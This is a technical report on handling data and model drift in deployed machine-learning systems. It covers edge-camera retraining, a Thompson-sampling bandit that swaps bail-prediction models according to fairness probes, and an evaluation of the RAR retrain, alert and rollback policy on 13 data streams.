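Besides bandwidth, privacy is a reason to retrain on the edge server, according to Microsoft Research's *Don't let data drift derail edge compute machine learning models*. Many European cities require operators to process traffic video on site. RECL has to send frames to its server, so such rules limit how far away the server can be. An edge server that retrains its own models can also keep working when its connection fails.

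### When one site drifts and another does not

In Nazar's tests, a model adapted to fog was 66.7% accurate on foggy images, 16.4% on images with other changes and 26.8% on clear ones, where a model adapted to clear images reached 74.6%. If an operator sent the fog version to every site because one harbour was foggy, the classifier would become much less accurate at sites with clear weather. The Toronto researchers saw a similar but much smaller loss of retention when they trained further on data from community hospitals.

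*ECCO* (2025) groups cameras whose data are drifting in similar ways and retrains one shared model for each group. This uses less computing power and data transfer than retraining a model for every camera, and it was more accurate than existing systems. The groups have to change when the drift does, since two cameras on the same road may record the same rain but different traffic.

A model that serves several sites may also not need retraining when the data at one of them drift. In *Maintenance of Model Resilience in Distributed Edge Learning Environments*, Wang, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues (2023) trained a model at one node on its own data plus samples from its neighbours, so that it could stand in if a neighbour failed. When they shifted one neighbour's data mildly, the error of that neighbour's own model almost tripled, from 0.47 to 1.29. The error of one type of shared model was higher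 to begin with but changed little, from 1.73 to 1.69. After severe shifts, both models had far higher errors. The experiments used artificial data and predicted a number instead of a class, so they don't show how large these effects would be for classifiers.

An operator can decide by running the four-way comparison separately for each site. If the new model does better at site A but worse at site B, the operator can deploy it only at A.

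### Starting at a site with no data

A service that moves to a new site has no local images to train on, a problem known as a cold start. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' test with one city, a small model trained on all the other cities performed poorly, while one trained on the first five windows from the city itself, about 17 minutes of video, did better. A camera that gets its labels from a teacher model can therefore get past the cold start quickly, but a site that relies on people or later events for labels can't.

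RECL's shared store fills some of this gap, because a new camera can receive a model trained for another camera nearby. But RECL's accuracy levelled off only after the system had processed about 32 hours of video, so the first cameras connected to a new store would find little in it.

Phones running Nazar start with a general model for clear conditions and use it whenever no adapted version matches. A phone in a new city could use the version adapted to snow on its first snowy day, because snow also causes drift in other cities. It would have no version adapted to a local peculiarity until enough phones there had sent images.

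Where privacy rules keep images at each site, neighbouring nodes can still help each other. In one method that Wang and colleagues propose for updating shared models, a node keeps its data but sends its model and a few summary statistics, such as the average and spread of its inputs. A new node could start from a neighbour's model and statistics, but these statistics would preserve far less detail about images than about a few sensor readings.

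### Keeping and replacing versions across nodes

Continuous retraining produces a new model per camera every few minutes, so the operator has to decide which to keep. RECL stores a retrained model only if it beats the other candidates by a margin, and 2% worked well. It deletes models that the server has chosen fewer than a set number of times in the last 3,000 selections, which is about a day of video. With that number set to four, this reduced the store from 830 models to about 150 over nearly 60 hours without lowering accuracy. A smaller store also saves computing power, because RECL has to update its selector network whenever models are added.

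Keeping models for only one day is risky for rare conditions. After a week without snow, the snow models will be gone when it next snows. The operator can avoid this by moving unused models to cheap storage instead of deleting them, and restoring them when the forecast or season makes them likely to be needed.

Nazar keeps its versions on the phones, up to a limit. A new version replaces an older one for the same cause, and a version for rain in general replaces one for rain in New York. When the limit is reached, the phone removes the version that has gone longest without an update. For each image, the phone uses the version whose conditions match best, without contacting the cloud. In the test with European cities, one of the classifiers needed only three versions.

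With so many versions in use, operators need a record of which model made each prediction. Nazar logs the version, so an operator who discovers a bad update can find the predictions it affected and the phones that still have it. Kasnesis and colleagues' system checks file hashes to confirm that each node received the intended version.

Testing has to change too, because a single reference set of ordinary images would reject every specialised version. The fog model, for example, scored 26.8% on clear images. The operator needs a reference set for each condition, and also has to test the rule that chooses among the versions, because even a perfect snow model does harm if the weather service wrongly reports snow.

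*DIALER* (2026) aims to improve accuracy on rare classes in edge video systems that avoid retraining. *EdgeSync* (2025) still uses retraining but aims to deliver the updates faster.

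## A pool of bail-prediction models that replace one another

RECL sends each camera the stored model that is most accurate on freshly labelled frames. Anisetti and colleagues, the Milan group whose definitions of the two drifts this report uses, propose a similar way of switching models for applications where accuracy is not the only concern. The application keeps several trained models in a pool, assesses them all on one chosen property while it runs, and uses the best one to answer requests. In their test case, the models predict bail, the sum an arrested person pays to go free until trial, and the property is fairness.

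The application switches to another model whenever that model scores better, and nobody has to find out why the old one got worse. If this works, an operator can respond to model drift and data drift in the same way.

### Scoring fairness without knowing the right answer

The method needs to classify each prediction as a success or failure. *A Methodology for Non-Functional Property Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, does this by testing the model on altered copies of a person's record. The program makes ten copies, one for each combination of two genders and five recorded categories of race, and leaves age, offence and the other entries unchanged. The model predicts a bail amount for each copy, and the program computes the variance of the ten amounts, which is their average squared distance from the mean. A model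 that ignores gender and race gives ten equal amounts, so the variance is zero.

Three of the failures in the 2020 paper look like this:

| Person | Predicted bail | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 31 | $10,000 as a woman, $500,000 as a man | 60,025,000,000 |
| Aged 30 | $1,650,000 if Black, $1,700,000 otherwise | 400,000,000 |
| Aged 33 | $5,000 if Asian, Black or Hispanic, $15,050 if white, $20,300 if race is indeterminate | 41,313,600 |

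The variance measures the size of the differences but not their direction. The model set a lower bail for the 30-year-old as a Black person, and an equally large difference in the opposite direction would have given the same score.

In the 2020 experiments, a variance below 200 counted as a success. If a model predicts one amount for women and another for men, the variance is the square of half the gap, so any gap above about $28 fails. The limit doesn't change with the size of the bail, so a $30 gap fails on a bail of $500,000, where it hardly matters, while a $25 gap passes on a bail of $100.

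Probing doesn't require knowing what the right bail would have been, so the application can score a model on a request it has just answered, without waiting for labels. However, the score doesn't measure accuracy, so even a model that sets the same bail for everyone passes every probe.

A model that never reads gender or race also passes the probe, even if it uses something else in their place. For example, the records include the facility where the person is held. If one facility holds only women, a model can learn to treat them differently through the facility code. The probe changes the gender but keeps the facility, so it will find no difference. The 2020 paper itself calls it naive to seek fairness by leaving out the protected attributes, but its score doesn't distinguish such a model from a fair one.

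### How the bandit chooses a model

Probing every model would take ten predictions per model on every request. To save work, the group treats the choice of model as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds. Each pull of an arm reveals a little more about that machine's odds, but pulls on a bad machine are wasted. Here each model is an arm, each probe is a pull, and a pull wins if the model passes.

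The program describes what it knows about each model with a Beta distribution, written Beta(α, β). This is a probability distribution over the model's unknown pass rate. The parameter α grows with each success and β with each failure, and the average is α / (α + β). After a few probes the distribution is wide, and after hundreds it is narrow. A window of assessment runs as follows:

1. When a request arrives, draw one random value from each model's Beta distribution and pick the model with the highest value. This rule is called Thompson sampling.
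2. Probe that model on the request, and add 1 to its α if it passes or to its β if it fails.
3. Draw a large batch of values from all the distributions and count how often each model comes out on top. The most frequent winner is the provisional leader.
4. In each simulated draw, work out how much better the highest value is than the leader's, as a percentage. This is the regret from stopping now. In the 2020 version the window closes when the regret is below 1% in 95% of the draws.
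5. Rank the models by α / (α + β), put the top one into service and open the next window.

During each window, the model that won the previous window answers the real requests. The probes are therefore a kind of shadow run, with most of the tests going to the most promising models in the pool.

Thompson sampling keeps testing doubtful models, but rarely. Suppose one model has a Beta(40, 2) distribution and another has Beta(3, 2), which is wide and averages 60%. The second model's sampled value is higher on about 2% of requests, and it gets the probe on those. If it is better than its short record suggests, these probes will raise its average.

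The stopping rule closes a window early when one model is clearly ahead. If the leader's pass rate is modeled as Beta(110, 2) and a rival's as Beta(8, 4), the rival's simulated pass rate almost never comes close to the leader's. Two models that both pass 98% of the time each need roughly 1,000 probes before the regret falls far enough to stop, and by then the choice between them makes little difference.

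The 2020 paper tested the method on a decision tree, a model that predicts from the most similar past cases, and naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. Naive Bayes won, receiving 1,331 of the 1,401 probes on 986,977 records and 1,300 of 1,401 on a smaller set of 114,135. Each run took about 100 seconds on a laptop. The paper credits the stopping rule for ending both runs early, but both ended at exactly 1,401 probes, which suggests that the built-in minimum number of probes determined when they stopped. With only 50 records the winner was unclear, since naive Bayes received 23 probes and the other two received 17 and 10.

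### Memory and early substitution

An ordinary bandit algorithm assumes that the odds of success never change, so a model with a long record of successes would keep its lead long after it began to fail. *New Paper Accepted* (Bena, 2024), a summary by one of the five authors, describes the later version as a dynamic bandit, which works in successive windows and carries only part of its memory from one window to the next.

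In the group's example, a model finishes a window with Beta(110, 2), which gives it a ranking score of 110/112, or 98.2%. With 10% memory, it starts the next window at Beta(11, 1), because a tenth of 110 is 11 and a tenth of 2 is 0.2, which is raised to 1. Its score is now 11/12, or 91.7%. The model keeps a head start, but a few bad results are enough to cancel it.

The amount of memory decides how many. Suppose that the same model starts to pass only half its probes. The table shows about how many probes it takes before its score falls below 80%:

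| Memory kept | Probes needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2 |
| 10% | 5 |
| 25% | 16 |
| All | 68 |

Forgetting also lets the application retest models that performed poorly. If the counts carried over in full, the application would rarely probe a model that ended a window on Beta(5, 20). With the counts reduced to about Beta(1, 2), it tests the model again and can detect whether the model suits current conditions.

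A window may still take hundreds of probes to close, and the serving model can degrade badly in the meantime. The group therefore sets a threshold for early substitution, and the application replaces the model as soon as its degradation passes that threshold. A low threshold limits unfair decisions but causes more replacements based on little evidence.

### What the experiment found

The later experiment also used records from Connecticut, whose Department of Correction publishes a daily list of people held awaiting trial. Anisetti and colleagues trained five naive Bayes models and dropped one, so four competed. Over ten test sets, the average number of model changes fell as memory grew:

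| Memory | Average number of changes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 34 |
| 10% | 20 |
| 25% | 16 |

Fewer model changes mean less prediction churn, which matters because churn can lead to different bail for two people with the same record who appear a week apart. But more memory also left a larger residual error, measured as the shortfall against a version of the method with no memory. This measure favours short memories because it treats the best model in the newest window as the right choice, even when that model won by luck.

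In 89% of cases, early substitutions matched the decision the same method would have made using the full window. When a substitution was needed, the method chose the right model 93% of the time.

We can learn little about drift from these results, because the researchers did not introduce any, for example by retraining a model badly halfway through, changing the mix of detainees or corrupting a field. The changes of model came from ordinary variation between windows. Such changes are likely under this design because the pool is meant to contain models that behave similarly. If four models were exactly equal, a bandit with no memory would pick one at random in each window and change models after three windows in four on average, without any gain in fairness.

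The experiment also lacks the most useful comparison, with the single best model left in place throughout. If that model had done as well, the pool would have added only extra work and needless model changes. A better test of whether the pool helps would introduce a known fault at a known time and count the unfair predictions the application made before it switched models, compared with those made under an operator who kept the model, rolled it back or retrained it.

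### Properties other than accuracy

The 2020 taxonomy has 13 non-functional properties, which concern how a program does its work rather than what the work is. They include fairness, privacy, security, scalability and explainability (as part of transparency). The group left matching each property to a score for future research.

Some matches are easy. The program can time each answer and count a slow one as a failure. It can test robustness by changing an input slightly and checking that the class stays the same. This is another use of probing and needs no labels. For explainability, the 2020 paper suggests adapting a function that divides a prediction among the input features by their Shapley values. Privacy is much harder, because one request can't show whether a model leaks its training data. Legality is harder for the same reason.

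The bandit can also choose models by accuracy, but then scoring each success or failure has to wait for the correct answer, which brings back label delay. An operator who swaps models based on fairness should check each model's accuracy before adding it to the pool, because the bandit won't detect an inaccurate one. The 2020 paper accepts this limitation for bail and ranks fairness above precision.

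Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2025), in *ML assurance in 6G-enabled edge-cloud continuum workflows*, have since defined confidentiality, integrity and availability for machine-learning models and tested a method of checking integrity. *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, by Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, covers the certification of applications based on large language models. Neither paper extends the bandit or provides the missing test under drift.

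### Other systems that choose among models

*FlexiFlow* (Jindal and Malik, 2026) uses the same idea to select models in workflows that combine several, such as one that reads identity cards. The user writes assertions that a correct output must satisfy, for example that a date of birth lies in the past, and the system tries another model when the current model's output fails them. Like fairness probes, these assertions need no labels. Switching models raised accuracy by up to 23%, and reusing intermediate results made the system 48% more efficient than running whole workflows one after another.

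Jindal and Malik found ordinary Thompson sampling insufficient for this purpose, so their bandit also accounts for how long each model takes and how the steps of the workflow depend on one another. A bail model's prediction doesn't depend on other steps, so ordinary Thompson sampling may be enough there.

*Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026), which studies how to choose a model for each query, describes another limit of Thompson sampling. The method pools all the queries, so its counts settle on each model's average accuracy. The bail bandit has the same weakness because it uses one model for all defendants. Suppose that model A passes 90% of probes for minor offences and 70% for serious ones, while B passes 75% and 95%. If the two kinds of case are equally common, A averages 80% and B 85%, so the bandit uses B for every case. Using A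 for minor offences and B for serious ones would raise the average to 92.5%. RECL and Nazar choose models by scene or condition for this reason.

### The case for responding without a diagnosis

Take a pool with two models. Model A fails half its probes in drug cases and none in other cases, and drug cases make up a tenth of the total. Model B fails 12% of its probes in every kind of case. Two different things could then go wrong:

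| Situation | A passes | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95% | 88% |
| Drug cases rise to 40% (data drift) | 80% | 88% |
| Partial retraining makes A fail 20% everywhere (model drift) | 80% | 88% |

The bandit records the same drop in A's score in both situations and switches to B, which is the right choice both times. An engineer who first spent a day finding the cause would make the same choice a day later. If police then make fewer drug arrests, A's score recovers and the bandit switches back to A.

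This works because the bandit keeps measuring how every model in the pool scores on new data, the right-hand column of the four-way comparison. If the operator keeps the previous version in the pool after each update, the application automatically rolls back to it when the update scores worse. The 2020 paper describes this use, in which the program compares a partially retrained model with the original.

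A pool of models that replace one another is a serious counter-example to the view that model drift and data drift need different responses. A bandit with a low threshold could also act within a few dozen requests, whereas Cloudflare's engineers took 129 minutes to find the cause of their outage.

Fixed pools suit organisations that distrust retraining. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025), co-written by three of the Milan authors, draws on 25 interviews with developers, auditors and researchers. Assessors found it hard to tell desired changes in a system from undesired ones, and interviewees named the risk of undesired changes as a main reason why organisations typically do not retrain. With a pool of four frozen models, an auditor can examine every model, and each has passed its tests, although the order in which they will be used remains unpredictable.

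### Where ignoring the cause fails

Substitution is safe only when some model in the pool suits the new conditions and the score reflects what the operator cares about. Brecker and colleagues recall that the accuracy of an Instacart system that suggested replacements for out-of-stock groceries fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic changed how people shopped. Models trained before then would probably all have become less accurate, because none had seen such shopping. A bandit would still have selected one of them, since it only ranks the models against one another. The operator therefore also needs a minimum score, below which a person takes over.

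Models trained on the same records by the same method, like the five naive Bayes models, are especially likely to fail together. Adding a model trained on other years or with another algorithm protects better against this than adding a fifth of the same type.

Brecker and colleagues also describe Zillow's house-buying program, which overestimated prices, lost $304 million and closed in November 2021. The company had failed to adjust its algorithm as the market changed, so this was data drift under the definitions used here, although the paper calls it model drift. Switching models would have helped only if Zillow had kept one that fitted the new market.

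Corrupt inputs are more dangerous because they may not lower the score. Suppose a fault in the record system labels every offence "other". Model A fails probes only in drug cases, and no case is now labelled as one, so its pass rate rises from 95% to 100%. The bandit keeps A in service even though A is setting bail without any information about the offence. The probe would also miss a fault in the gender or race field, because it overwrites both fields with every possible value.

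Even when corruption does lower the score, substitution only finds the model that performs best on bad records. This does less harm than retraining on those records, because the models in the pool don't change and the one that works best on clean records can return after the repair. But switching models can hide the fault, which may then go unrepaired for months unless the application also sends an alert with each substitution.

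A fairness score doesn't detect concept drift either. If a new law abolishes cash bail for minor offences, the correct amount for many people becomes zero. The old models keep setting bail as before, and their probes pass just as often.

When the pool has no suitable models left, the operator has to decide when to train a new one. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) uses a bandit algorithm to choose between waiting and fine-tuning. The algorithm learns from delayed labels which choice works better. It did better than common rules of thumb, including a fixed schedule that retrained equally often, and took less running time.

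*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a factory system that combines both approaches. In each cycle it tests several model variants on past data and advances the best one, regardless of why the others did worse, so the chosen variant can change with the seasons. It also checks weekly whether to retrain, and a known cause, such as a new tool or machine maintenance, can trigger retraining. The models come in two linked stages, and the system has to identify which models got worse so that it can retrain only the later stage when the earlier one hasn't degraded.

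## Retrain, alert or roll back: a test on 13 data streams

The bail application switches models without finding out why the old one got worse. In November 2026, Sadeghian and colleagues published a test of RAR (retrain, alert and rollback), a policy that does consider whether the inputs are corrupt. For each record that arrives, RAR carries on, retrains the classifier, alerts an operator or returns to the previous model. The researchers predicted that it would never do meaningfully worse than simpler policies, and would do much better when labels were scarce, retraining was expensive or inputs were corrupt, but the results did not support this.

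### Detectors that track the error rate

RAR needs a detector to first flag possible drift, and the operator can choose among several. Sadeghian and colleagues use "drift" for concept drift only, but their detectors respond to anything that raises the classifier's error rate. These detectors need the correct labels, unlike the tests that hospitals can run on unlabelled records.

The drift detection method (DDM) keeps a running error rate. After i predictions, let p be the share that were wrong and s = √(p(1 − p)/i) its standard deviation. DDM remembers p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min, and then applies two limits:

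- Warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 · s_min
- Drift: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 · s_min

At the warning level, according to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), DDM starts building a new model while the old one goes on answering.

Suppose a classifier has made 100 errors in 1,000 predictions, its best record so far. Then p_min is 10%, s_min is 0.95 points and the drift limit is 12.8%. If the true error rate jumps to 30%, DDM issues a warning after about 50 more predictions and reports drift after about 104. If the classifier had made 10,000 predictions at 10% before the jump, DDM would need about 310 to report drift, because the new errors are averaged with more earlier predictions.

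Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) avoids this dilution. It keeps a list of recent results, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and tries many ways of cutting the list into an older and a newer part. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than a threshold ε, ADWIN reports drift and drops the older part. For parts of n₀ and n₁ results, n in total, the basic threshold is

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

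The user sets δ, which limits the risk of a false alarm. With δ = 0.002, the basic version of ADWIN needs about 225 predictions to detect the jump in error rate from 10% to 30% after 1,000 predictions at the lower rate. Commonly used versions have a tighter threshold and detect changes sooner. Small changes take far longer to detect. For a rise from 10% to 15%, the basic version needs about 6,850 predictions on each side of the cut.

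*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) recommends DDM for sudden changes and a variant, EDDM, for moderately gradual ones. EDDM measures the distance between successive errors instead of counting them, but it is sensitive to noise, so it raises more false alarms.

None of these detectors can distinguish corrupt inputs from real drift, so RAR has a separate filter that checks the features themselves and keeps visibly corrupt records out of the detector's memory.

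### Three conditions for retraining

RAR retrains only when all three of these conditions hold:

1. The detector has reported drift and estimated its onset.
2. At least 70% of the training window has labels. The window starts at the estimated onset and covers up to 2,700 records, so the new model learns only from data after the change.
3. The model has lost at least five points of accuracy. RAR compares its accuracy on the latest 500 labelled records with its accuracy on 1,000 records from before the onset.

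The earlier sample ends 200 records before the estimated onset. Detectors react late, so the records just before the estimate may already come from the changed data. Including them could make the old accuracy look too low and the drop in accuracy too small.

The third condition measures how much accuracy the old model has lost, which may differ from how much a new model would gain. If a sensor has become permanently noisier, the old model's accuracy may fall by ten points, and retraining cannot recover them.

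If the detector reports drift but the second or third condition fails, RAR sends an alert and monitors the old model more closely for a set period. It also sends an alert when accuracy drops noticeably but the detector hasn't reported drift. If the missing labels arrive while the detector's report is still active, RAR can move from an alert to retraining.

Waiting for labels takes up much of the response time. In the paper's example, the data change at record 9,500, labels arrive 800 records late, and 70% of the window is 1,890 records. Retraining can therefore start at 9,500 + 800 + 1,890 − 1 = 12,189. The new model then has to pass a canary release in two stages, each of which also has to wait for labels:

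| Step | Wait (records) | Ends at about |
|---|---|---|
| Collect enough labels to retrain | 800 + 1,890 = 2,690 | 12,190 |
| First canary stage | 800 + 1,500 = 2,300 | 14,490 |
| Second canary stage | 800 + 600 = 1,400 | 15,890 |

The cycle takes 6,390 records, and label delay accounts for 2,400 of them because it occurs three times. If the data change again during the cycle, the new model's training data will already be out of date when it enters full service.

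Longer label delays quickly make the cycle impractical. The paper's timing works only if the training window is at least as long as the label delay divided by 0.3, which is 2,667 records here. A fraud detector that handles 1,000 payments a day and gets their labels 30 days later has a delay of 30,000 payments, so its window must hold 100,000 and the cycle lasts about 162 days. Accepting a window with only half its labels would still leave a cycle of about 122 days. More computing power would hardly help, since nearly all of that time is spent waiting for payments and their labels.

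### The canary release and the two waiting states

In the first canary stage, the new model answers one record in five until 300 of those records have labels. In the second, it answers every record until 600 have labels, while the old model does a shadow run on the same records. RAR rolls back during either stage for any of three reasons:

- The new model is more than three points less accurate than the old one on the canary records.
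- The inputs are corrupt. RAR concludes this when, over several checks in a row, a feature's average or spread is more than three standard deviations from its history, too many values are missing, or a feature is stuck at one value.
- Over a completed stage, the new model does worse than always guessing the most common class.

RAR also rolls back if labels stop arriving for too long. It does not roll back just because the two models often disagree, since after an abrupt change in the correct answers, a good new model disagrees with the outdated one on nearly every record. A limit on prediction churn would therefore reject the model the operator needs.

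A model that survives both stages still has to show that it is better. RAR looks only at records where one model was right and the other wrong. If the new model won a of these and the old model b, the new one takes over when

z = (a − b) / √(a + b) ≥ 1

If only the new model is correct on 50 records and only the old model on 35, z is 1.6 and the new model stays. If the counts are 45 and 38, z is 0.8 and the old model is restored, even though the new one made fewer errors. A canary of 600 records can't detect small gains reliably. If the models differ in correctness on 10% of records, 600 labels give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 2.4 percentage points, while the same chance of detecting a one-point gain requires about 3,400 labels.

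RAR can roll back a model only during the canary release. If a model passes and then fails a week later, RAR can send an alert or retrain, but it cannot restore the previous model the way Microsoft did with its spam filter.

After a rollback, RAR waits before retraining, and the length of the wait depends on the cause. If the new model was poor, RAR waits 1,500 records, because another model trained on nearly the same data would probably fail again. It can retrain sooner if accuracy falls much further, labels are available and the inputs are clean. If the inputs were corrupt, any new model would learn the fault, so RAR may not retrain, however low its accuracy falls, until 200 records in a row look clean or 5,000 records have passed. The input check needs no labels, so RAR can detect a repair without the 800-record delay.

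### Putting a price on each response

Sadeghian and colleagues score a policy by its net utility:

U = correct predictions − C_r · N_r − C_a · N_a − C_b · N_b

N_r, N_a and N_b are the numbers of retraining runs, alerts and rollbacks, and each C is the cost of one such action, measured in prediction errors. The researchers assume that an alert has 5% of the cost of a retraining run and a rollback has 20%. The cost ratio ρ is the number of errors that are as costly as one retraining run.

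Suppose that over 100,000 records policy A gets 90,000 right with 20 retraining runs, and policy B gets 89,800 right with three runs, ten alerts and two rollbacks. B's actions count as 3 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 3.9 runs. At ρ = 1, A scores 89,980 and B scores 89,796. At ρ = 100, A scores 88,000 and B scores 89,410. The scores are equal at ρ = 200 / 16.1, or about 12. A policy that retrains sparingly can therefore be worth using only when ρ is above some value, and if ρ is high enough, never retraining is better still.

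The test used eight real streams: electricity prices, forest types, poker hands, flight delays, weather and three sets of sensor readings from insects. The other five were real streams into which the researchers had inserted a change at a known point. RAR competed with six simpler policies:

- never respond
- retrain every 2,700 records
- retrain whenever ADWIN reports drift and deploy the new model at once
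- send alerts only
- retrain on ADWIN's reports but put each new model through the canary
- retrain on ADWIN's reports only when the expected gain exceeds the cost

All seven used the same kind of decision tree. Each policy with a canary ran 30 times, but only the choice of records sent to the new model varied between runs, so the 30 runs are not 30 independent tests.

### Results when retraining was cheap and when it was expensive

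At ρ = 1, either scheduled or detector-triggered retraining had the highest utility on every stream, with a tie on poker hands, where nothing drifted. The table shows six of the 13:

| Stream | No response | Scheduled retraining | Detector-triggered retraining | RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 32,430 | 33,157 | 32,538 | 32,623 |
| Forest types | 237,095 | 391,981 | 401,208 | 372,416 |
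| Poker hands | 513,697 | 513,318 | 513,697 | 513,697 |
| Insects, abrupt change | 171,634 | 194,122 | 187,024 | 189,793 |
| Insects, recurring change | 78,499 | 245,533 | 219,997 | 200,903 |
| Weather | 12,454 | 12,585 | 12,446 | 12,452 |

RAR clearly beat detector-triggered retraining on three streams. Its average rank among the six policies that ignore cost was 3.65, where 1 is best, compared with 1.77 for the schedule.

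RAR did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams there was a range of prices in which it beat the schedule, the detector-triggered policy and no response all at once:

| Stream | Range of ρ |
|---|---|
| Electricity, brief corruption and then drift | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest types | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest types, gradual change added | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity, abrupt change added | 237 to 961 |

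These four streams come from only two datasets, and in three of them the researchers inserted the change themselves. Four other streams had no such range, and on the remaining five its limits differed between runs. Whether a real service falls inside a range depends on what retraining and wrong answers cost it. If a retraining run costs $20 and a wrong answer costs $0.10, ρ is 200, which lies within three of the four ranges. If a wrong answer costs $20, as a missed fraud might, ρ is 1 and a simple schedule is better.

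RAR's strongest competitor multiplied the model's loss of accuracy by the expected number of records until the next alarm, and retrained if the result exceeded the cost of retraining. For example, a loss of five points over 10,000 records means 500 extra errors, so retraining is justified if it costs less than 500 errors. At ρ of 10 or less, the competitor clearly beat RAR on ten of the 13 streams. At ρ = 1,000, RAR won on five and clearly lost on seven. Some of RAR's wins came from a flaw in the competitor, which almost stopped retraining on the two forest streams, where its accuracy fell to 42.5% and 25.4%.

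The length of the cycle predicted fairly well where RAR would fail. Seven streams had a known pattern of change. On the three with enough time between changes, RAR beat detector-triggered retraining on two at ρ = 1, and on the third once ρ was above 64. On the four where changes came too fast or never stopped, it clearly lost on three and tied on one. On the weather stream with recurring changes 2,253 records apart, the sample of "old" accuracy included records from earlier conditions and was off by 31 points, six times the loss RAR was meant to detect. Seven streams is a small sample, and one of the two wins at ρ = 1 became a loss when the researchers replaced the decision tree with a naive Bayes classifier.

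On the five streams with inserted changes, RAR retrained before the change between one eighth and one third as often as the detector-triggered policy. In the abrupt case, it did so twice per run, compared with 17 times. Not all of these early runs were mistakes, because the underlying real data also drift. Avoiding them also rarely helped at ρ = 1, where RAR had lower utility on four of the five streams. At that setting, the penalty for a retraining run is no more than that for one wrong answer, so skipping a run gains little.

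### Why removing the canary helped

Sadeghian and colleagues also ran RAR without its canary, which removed rollback as well, since RAR can roll back only during a canary. At ρ = 1, utility rose on 11 of the 13 streams, fell on one and stayed the same on the poker hands stream. Adding a canary to detector-triggered retraining also lowered utility on 11 streams.

Part of the reason is delay. Suppose the new model is ten points more accurate. During the first stage, the old model still answers 80% of 2,300 records, which means about 184 fewer correct answers. Rejecting the new model would mean 1,000 fewer if the next one arrives 10,000 records later. On the forest stream, adding the canary to detector-triggered retraining led to about 57 rollbacks per run, and many of the rejected models would have improved accuracy. A sample of a few hundred records is also a poor guide to the next 10,000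 when the data are changing.

This is evidence against small canaries for models that an operator replaces often and with few resources. It applies less to a spam filter or a bot detector, because the utility formula counts every error equally. Blocking a customer's contract counts the same as letting through an advertisement, and each error has the same weight even when thousands occur at once. The result may also reverse if the formula penalizes retraining more heavily, because the version without a canary retrained more often, 99 times instead of about 60 on the forest stream.

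### What the corruption streams measured

The corruption streams should show whether knowing the cause helps, since RAR treats corrupt inputs as a separate case and the simpler policies do not. Two of these streams use the flight-delay data. In the blatant version, every feature takes random values from record 338,570 onward, which is the last 37% of the stream. In the subtle version, some records switch to another unit and some values are missing, in amounts chosen so that the filter does not catch them.

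| Flight-delay stream | No response | Detector-triggered retraining | RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 289,503 | 330,968 | 302,233 |
| Subtle corruption | 291,741 | 327,337 | 301,518 |
| Blatant corruption | 291,319 | 314,664 | 291,868 |

RAR's filter caught 99.9% of the blatant corruption and raised no false alarms. Even so, RAR did about as well as doing nothing and trailed detector-triggered retraining by 22,796. The subtle corruption was meant to get past the filter, which caught 0.5% of it, and the canary was supposed to stop the bad models. The canary triggered a rollback after the onset in 22 of 30 runs, but RAR still trailed by 25,819. Sadeghian and colleagues conclude that their prediction about rollback failed.

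The first row shows that RAR was already 28,735 behind on the original data, which suggests that corruption doesn't explain most of its deficit. The researchers give two causes. RAR trained on 1,890 to 2,289 labelled records, while the other policies had 2,700, and the decision tree split its data too finely on flight numbers, of which there are 6,585. On the blatant stream, a naive Bayes classifier under the same policy reached 58.3% accuracy, compared with 54.3% for the tree.

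The corruption itself hurt RAR less than detector-triggered retraining. Compared with the first row of each column, detector-triggered retraining lost 16,304 correct answers under blatant corruption, while RAR lost 10,365. Under subtle corruption, they lost 3,631 and 715. The classifier that nobody retrained did slightly better on noise than on real flights, which shows how little it was getting from its inputs. A dataset with more predictive features would have made a better test.

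The test also leaves out the main benefit of recognising corruption, which is that someone repairs the fault. In the flight streams the corruption never ends, and although RAR can send an alert, no engineer responds to it. At Cloudflare, by contrast, finding the faulty file ended the outage within the hour. Retraining on corrupt data is a reasonable response to a permanent fault, but it usually makes a model perform worse once the inputs return to normal, and these streams stop before that happens.

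On a third stream, the electricity data, the fault was temporary. Sadeghian and colleagues corrupted about 2,270 of the 45,312 records and later inserted a genuine change. RAR rolled back because of the corruption in every run. It classified 207 more records correctly than detector-triggered retraining, but 387 fewer than scheduled retraining. Its lead over detector-triggered retraining is the one that reversed with naive Bayes.

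The two waiting states provide the clearest evidence that the cause matters. The researchers compared RAR with a version that waits 5,000 records after every rollback, whatever the reason. The two versions scored the same on the stream designed for this test, because an earlier rollback had upset the timing. The researchers then built another stream, in which corrupted records were followed by 500 clean ones and then a genuine change. In all 30 runs, the fixed wait was still running when the change arrived, while RAR had detected the clean inputs and had been free to retrain since 146 records before the change. RAR's accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 62.5% for the fixed wait.

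Sadeghian and colleagues made this stream after the first one showed no difference, and they say both versions would have locked if the change had come 200 records earlier. The result shows that knowing the cause of a rollback can help, but not how often it does.

### Other rules for when to retrain

That a simple schedule did so well is not peculiar to this test. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared three rules under a fixed budget of 5, 10 or 20 retraining runs per stream. The first retrains on a schedule, the second when the recent error rate passes a threshold, and the third when ADWIN reports drift. The table shows accuracy after the change on simulated concept drift, for a model that stays frozen between retraining runs:

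| Rule | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

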